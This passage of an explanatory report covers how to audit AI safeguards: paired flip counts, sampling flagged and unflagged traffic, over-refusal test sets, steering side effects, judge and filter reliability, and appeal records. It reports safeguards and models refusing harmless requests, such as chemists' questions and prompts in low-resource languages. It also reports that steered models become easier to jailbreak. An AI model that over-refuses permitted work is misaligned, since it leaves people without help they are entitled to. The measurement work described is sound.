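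The missing counts also determine how strong the evidence is. McNemar's test, the usual test for paired results, uses only the items whose outcome changed. If the safeguard had no overall effect, each change would be equally likely to be a fix or a break. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with eight fixes and one break among 20 items. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 3.9% of the time. GPT-4's net loss of eight answers would be strong evidence of harm if eight were spoiled and none repaired, since a split that uneven would occur by chance 0.8% of the time. It would be weak evidence if 17 were spoiled and nine repaired, because a split at least that uneven would occur 17% of the time.

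Pairing also lets an audit use fewer items. Across 40 comparisons from a public leaderboard, *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that a paired test needed a median of 2.15 times fewer items than the number given by the standard formula for independent samples.

Shen and colleagues provide a good model for reporting flips. They replaced about 13% of a small model's tokens with a stronger model's choices and counted the flips on each of six mathematics tests. The "right before" and "right after" columns below follow from their published percentages:

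| Test | Problems | Right before | Wrong → right | Right → wrong | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 30 | 1 | 20 | 0 | 21 |
| AIME25 | 30 | 0 | 17 | 0 | 17 |
| AMC23 | 40 | 17 | 20 | 1 | 36 |
| GSM8K | 100 | 82 | 18 | 1 | 99 |
| MATH500 | 100 | 67 | 32 | 0 | 99 |
| OlympiadBench | 100 | 21 | 45 | 1 | 65 |
| Total | 400 | 188 | 152 | 3 | 337 |

The flips account exactly for the change in every row. Published figures don't always agree like this; the counts in *The Intervention Paradox*, for example, don't match its success rates. The recovery rate is 152 out of 212, or 72%, and the disruption rate is 3 out of 188, or 1.6%. The two AIME tests had no right-to-wrong flips, but this is weak evidence of a low disruption rate because only one of their 60 answers was right to begin with.

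The table has one serious weakness as a guide to ordinary use, because Shen and colleagues sampled eight answers to each problem and counted the problem as solved if any of the eight was right. A problem that went from eight right answers to one would count as unchanged. This scoring can hide damage. With a slightly larger model and a lighter intervention, the share of GSM8K problems with at least one right answer rose from 93% to 97%, while the accuracy of individual answers fell from 75.4% to 72.0%. Users normally get one answer, so an audit should count flips in single answers too.

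When there are more than two possible outcomes, the table needs another column for cases where the safeguard replaces one wrong answer with another. *Where LLM Annotators Fail* (2026) reports a log of 4,787 corrections to machine-made labels, with the old, new and true label for each. Of these, 56.8% produced the true label, 23.0% replaced a correct label with a wrong one, and the rest replaced one wrong label with another.

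Auditors also have to choose a denominator for the damage rate. In the Phi-3.5-mini experiment, steering broke 52 correct decisions, which was 20% of all correct decisions in the test but 56% of those on which the detector fired. Li and Li recommend reporting both rates. The first can be low simply because the detector rarely fires. On Qwen3-8B, steering broke none of 211 correct decisions, but the detector had fired on only six of them, so the true damage rate among correct decisions on which it fires could still be as high as 39%.

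### Sampling flagged and unflagged requests

Test sets with known answers don't reveal how a safeguard behaves on real traffic, so people have to review a sample. Suppose a service receives a million requests and its classifier flags 10,000. Reviewers read 400 randomly chosen flagged requests and 3,000 randomly chosen unflagged ones:

| Group | Requests | Reviewed | Found | Estimate for the whole group |
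|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 400 | 320 benign | 7,600 to 8,400 benign |
| Not flagged | 990,000 | 3,000 | 0 harmful | 0 to about 990 harmful |

The first estimate is 80%, with a 95% margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2/400), or about four percentage points. The second uses the rule of three. If *n* randomly chosen cases contain no misses, the true miss rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Here that upper bound is 0.1%, or 990 of the 990,000 cases.

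So the reviewers know fairly precisely how often a flag is wrong, but not how many harmful requests the classifier misses. It caught about 2,000, which would be all of them if it missed none, but only about two-thirds if it missed 990.

Misses are harder to bound because they are rare and the group that contains them is huge. Each request in the sample represents 25 requests if it was flagged and 330 if it was not. Finding a single miss would have raised the estimated number of misses from zero to 330, with a plausible range from about eight to more than 1,800. Bringing the upper limit down to 99 would take 30,000 reviews without a miss. That limit assumes the reviewers recognise every harmful request they read, and it doubles if they overlook half of them.

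Flagged and unflagged requests need separate samples because a single random sample of 3,400 requests would contain only about 34 flagged ones. The margin of error on the share of wrong flags would be about 13 points instead of four. When reviewers combine the results of the separate samples, they have to weight each case by the number of requests it represents, because they have read a larger share of one group than of the other.

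Reviewers can find more misses by concentrating on scores just below the threshold. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) used this kind of design to check a classifier that searched police crash reports for mentions of pregnancy. The reviewers' sample heavily overrepresented reports with middling scores, so the analysis weighted each report to correct for this.

Focusing review on requests near the threshold leaves more uncertainty about misses elsewhere. Suppose 10,000 of the unflagged requests scored just below the threshold, and reviewers read 1,000 of those and 2,000 of the remaining 980,000. If they find 20 misses in the first group and none in the second, they can estimate that the first group contains about 200. But the second could still contain up to 1,470, because they read a much smaller share of it. Misses that score as clearly harmless remain the hardest to find.

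### Harmless requests that look harmful

Random traffic contains few requests like the one about killing a Python process, so auditors also use collections of them. XSTest, an early collection, has 250 safe prompts. Each accounts for 0.4 percentage points of the score, which makes small changes in a good safeguard hard to measure. Developers have also been able to tune their systems to it since 2023.

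OR-Bench and PHTest are later prompt sets. At least one set in an audit should come from a source the developers didn't use to train the safeguard or choose its threshold. Familiar prompts can hide mistakes, as they did with the Falcon-Mamba detector. An audit should also include ordinary material, such as the mathematics questions on which CAST failed.

Matched pairs of prompts help explain why a safeguard failed. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) uses a collection that pairs each malicious prompt with a similar benign one, translated from English into five Indian languages. A safeguard that refuses both prompts is probably reacting to their subject or wording, while one that answers both has missed the harm.

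An audit needs to report results by subject and language, because an average can hide problems in one group, as it hid the chemists' refusals. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) measured refusals of harmful and harmless prompts separately in each language. In languages with little training data, models refused 9.8% of harmless prompts on average but often answered harmful ones. Inside Gemma, harmful and harmless prompts in these languages remained distinguishable, but the harmful ones scored lower than usual. A threshold chosen on English text would miss many of them, although the same score might still work with a different threshold.

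A low rate of harmful answers in another language can also be misleading. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) examined 200 Chinese and Hindi answers that a judge had labelled as not harmful. Only 40.0% were real refusals. Another 51.5% either declined because of the language or failed to produce anything usable. An audit that counted all 200 as refusals would credit the safeguard for harmless answers that resulted from the model's weakness in a language such as Hindi.

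### Checking that steering changes only what it should

A steering vector can change the behaviour it targets but damage something else. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) divides checks for such damage into three kinds. General specificity means that the model keeps its fluency and unrelated abilities. Control specificity means that it keeps closely related behaviour, so a model steered to refuse less should still refuse harmful requests. Robust specificity means that it also keeps this related behaviour under altered conditions, such as a jailbreak.

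Goyal and Daumé tested five steering methods on models with up to 8 billion parameters. All five reduced over-refusal without harming general abilities or the refusal of plainly harmful requests. But the steered models were substantially more vulnerable when jailbreak text preceded those harmful requests. An audit without the jailbreak test would have passed all five methods. Of the 12 earlier steering methods and benchmarks they reviewed, two had checked related behaviour and none had checked it under altered conditions.

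The same thing happened when the researchers steered models to rely on the text in a prompt over their own knowledge. In one example, a model correctly names the Arkansas Razorbacks as the 1994 American college basketball champions. The researchers then add a sentence about Kentucky winning in 1996, and the steered model, which has learned to use any text in the prompt whether or not it is relevant, answers that Kentucky won in 1994.

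Continuing the conversation is another way to change the conditions of a test. *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models choose correctly between calling a tool, asking for missing information and declining. On Qwen3-8B, one steering method scored slightly higher than a written instruction on the first decision (42.0% against 40.5%) but much lower on the follow-up (16.25% against 24.5%).

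Auditors should also replace the steering vector with random ones of the same strength. On Phi-3.5-mini, Li and Li found a net gain of 55 decisions with the real vector and 14 with a random one, so the direction mattered. On Mistral-7B, the real vector gained 12 and random vectors gained 29 on average. Without the random vectors, an auditor could have mistaken the gain of 12 for a modest success.

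When a gate controls the steering, much of the audit should focus on the gate. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) tested gated steering of AI agents on 200 new scenarios per run, using criteria fixed in advance. The best steering direction varied between models, but the gate determined which cases the steering affected, regardless of direction.

### Checking the judges and filters

Most of these audits use a model or code to classify thousands of replies, so classification errors carry over into the audit. Model judges can miss a changed claim in a fluent rewrite, as Kaliutau's tests found. They can also rank replies similarly but differ on which ones are good enough.

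Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Steering Effectiveness in Large Language Models*, had GPT-4o-mini and Gemini Flash 2.5 score text from 72 steering conditions. One measure of agreement, the intraclass correlation, was 0.78, where 1 is perfect. Another, Krippendorff's alpha, was only 0.23. The difference arose because Gemini gave higher scores throughout, averaging 0.40 against 0.22. When the researchers rescaled each judge's scores to remove this difference, alpha rose to 0.85. (They describe the 0.78 as absolute agreement, but it matches the formula for consistency, which ignores a constant difference between judges.)

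The two judges are therefore fairly interchangeable for ranking steering methods, but not for counting successes. With a pass mark of 0.3, an average reply would pass with one judge and fail with the other. The study had no human scores, so it can't establish that either judge is right.

Simple filters have different weaknesses. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) asked three small models about Americans and North Koreans with mental health conditions. A filter flagged replies as refusals if they were very short or contained phrases such as "I can't". It flagged 67 of the 360 replies in the first set, and a check by hand confirmed 63 of those as refusals.

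That good result covers only the replies the filter caught. In the second set, the original filter missed 20 of 91 refusals because they contained a curly apostrophe instead of a straight one. All 20 were replies about North Koreans, so Llama 3.1 appeared to refuse prompts about North Koreans only 1.15 times as often as prompts about Americans. The corrected figure was 1.76. Checking a filter therefore requires the same two samples as checking a safeguard, one from what it caught and one from what it let through.

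Passing the refusals to a model judge didn't help. The Mistral judge, which checked replies for bias, flagged only one of 154 refusals. A polite refusal contains nothing biased, and a judge that evaluates one reply at a time can't detect that one group gets more refusals than another. Including the refusals even made the treatment of North Koreans look fairer. Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting refusal rates separately for each group, with a third category for replies that begin with a disclaimer and then answer.

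#### When reviewers disagree

Using several human reviewers helps correct for individual slips. In Tao and colleagues' experiment, individual people got 83.0% of the mathematics questions right at the first attempt, and the majority answer was right 90.3% of the time. But a vote can't settle a disagreement about what the right behaviour is. For example, people would disagree about whether the harmful choice is to give advice on safer drug injection or to refuse it.

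When reviewers disagree about which flags were wrong, auditors can report how much the result depends on the disagreement. Suppose two reviewers read the 400 flagged requests and agree that 300 are benign and 60 are harmful. The stricter reviewer considers the other 40 harmful, and the more lenient one considers them benign. The share of wrong flags is 75% by the stricter reviewer's labels and 85% by the more lenient one's. That ten-point range is wider than the margin of error from sampling, and reading more requests won't narrow it. Recording only a majority label would hide the range.

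### What an outsider needs to reconstruct a decision

Even a careful audit describes a system as it was on the day of the test. To investigate a particular decision later, an outsider needs a record of it:

| Record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| The request and any original answer | Running the case again, with the safeguard on and off |
| The score and the threshold | Distinguishing a borderline mistake from a confident one, and testing other thresholds |
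| The versions of the model, the safeguard and its written policy | Running the same system instead of its successor |
| The action, including any steering or rewriting settings | Working out what the intervention changed |
| The notice given to the user | Establishing whether the user could have known |
| Any appeal, and its outcome | Checking whether anyone corrected the mistake |

For the Python question, the record might contain a score of 0.7, a threshold of 0.6, a refusal, a notice, and an appeal that succeeded two days later. An investigator could see that a threshold of 0.75 would have avoided the mistake, then count how many harmful requests it would also have let through. That count requires scores for unflagged requests too, or at least a random sample of them. The records will contain private conversations, so developers will have to limit who can read them and how long they are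 stored.

Versions matter because a threshold can stop working without anyone changing it. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) studies probes that keep the same threshold while developers update the model whose activations they read. It counts a probe as damaged if its false-positive rate at least doubles or falls to half or less. A large fall in false positives may mean that the probe is also catching less harm. Running this check after every update would require a large set of harmless requests, because with only 250 prompts, one extra flag could double the rate.

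#### Why appeals aren't enough

Appeals are easy to collect and can reveal kinds of mistake that the auditors didn't think to test for. But they are a poor way to estimate how common mistakes are, because the people who appeal aren't a random sample of the people affected.

In the earlier example, about 8,000 of the 10,000 flagged requests were benign. If 5% of the users with benign requests appeal and 1% of the others do, the service receives 420 appeals, of which 400, or 95%, are justified. A developer who took 95% as the share of flags that were wrong would overestimate it by 15 percentage points. Appeals can also understate the errors that affect particular groups. If professional chemists appeal wrong flags at ten times the rate students do, an equal number of justified appeals from each group means that the safeguard wrongly flagged ten times as many students.

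Misses, such as the minors whom ChatGPT's age prediction fails to identify, don't appear in appeals. Interventions that users can't see don't appear either, so a developer could eliminate appeals by removing every notice, without correcting any mistakes.
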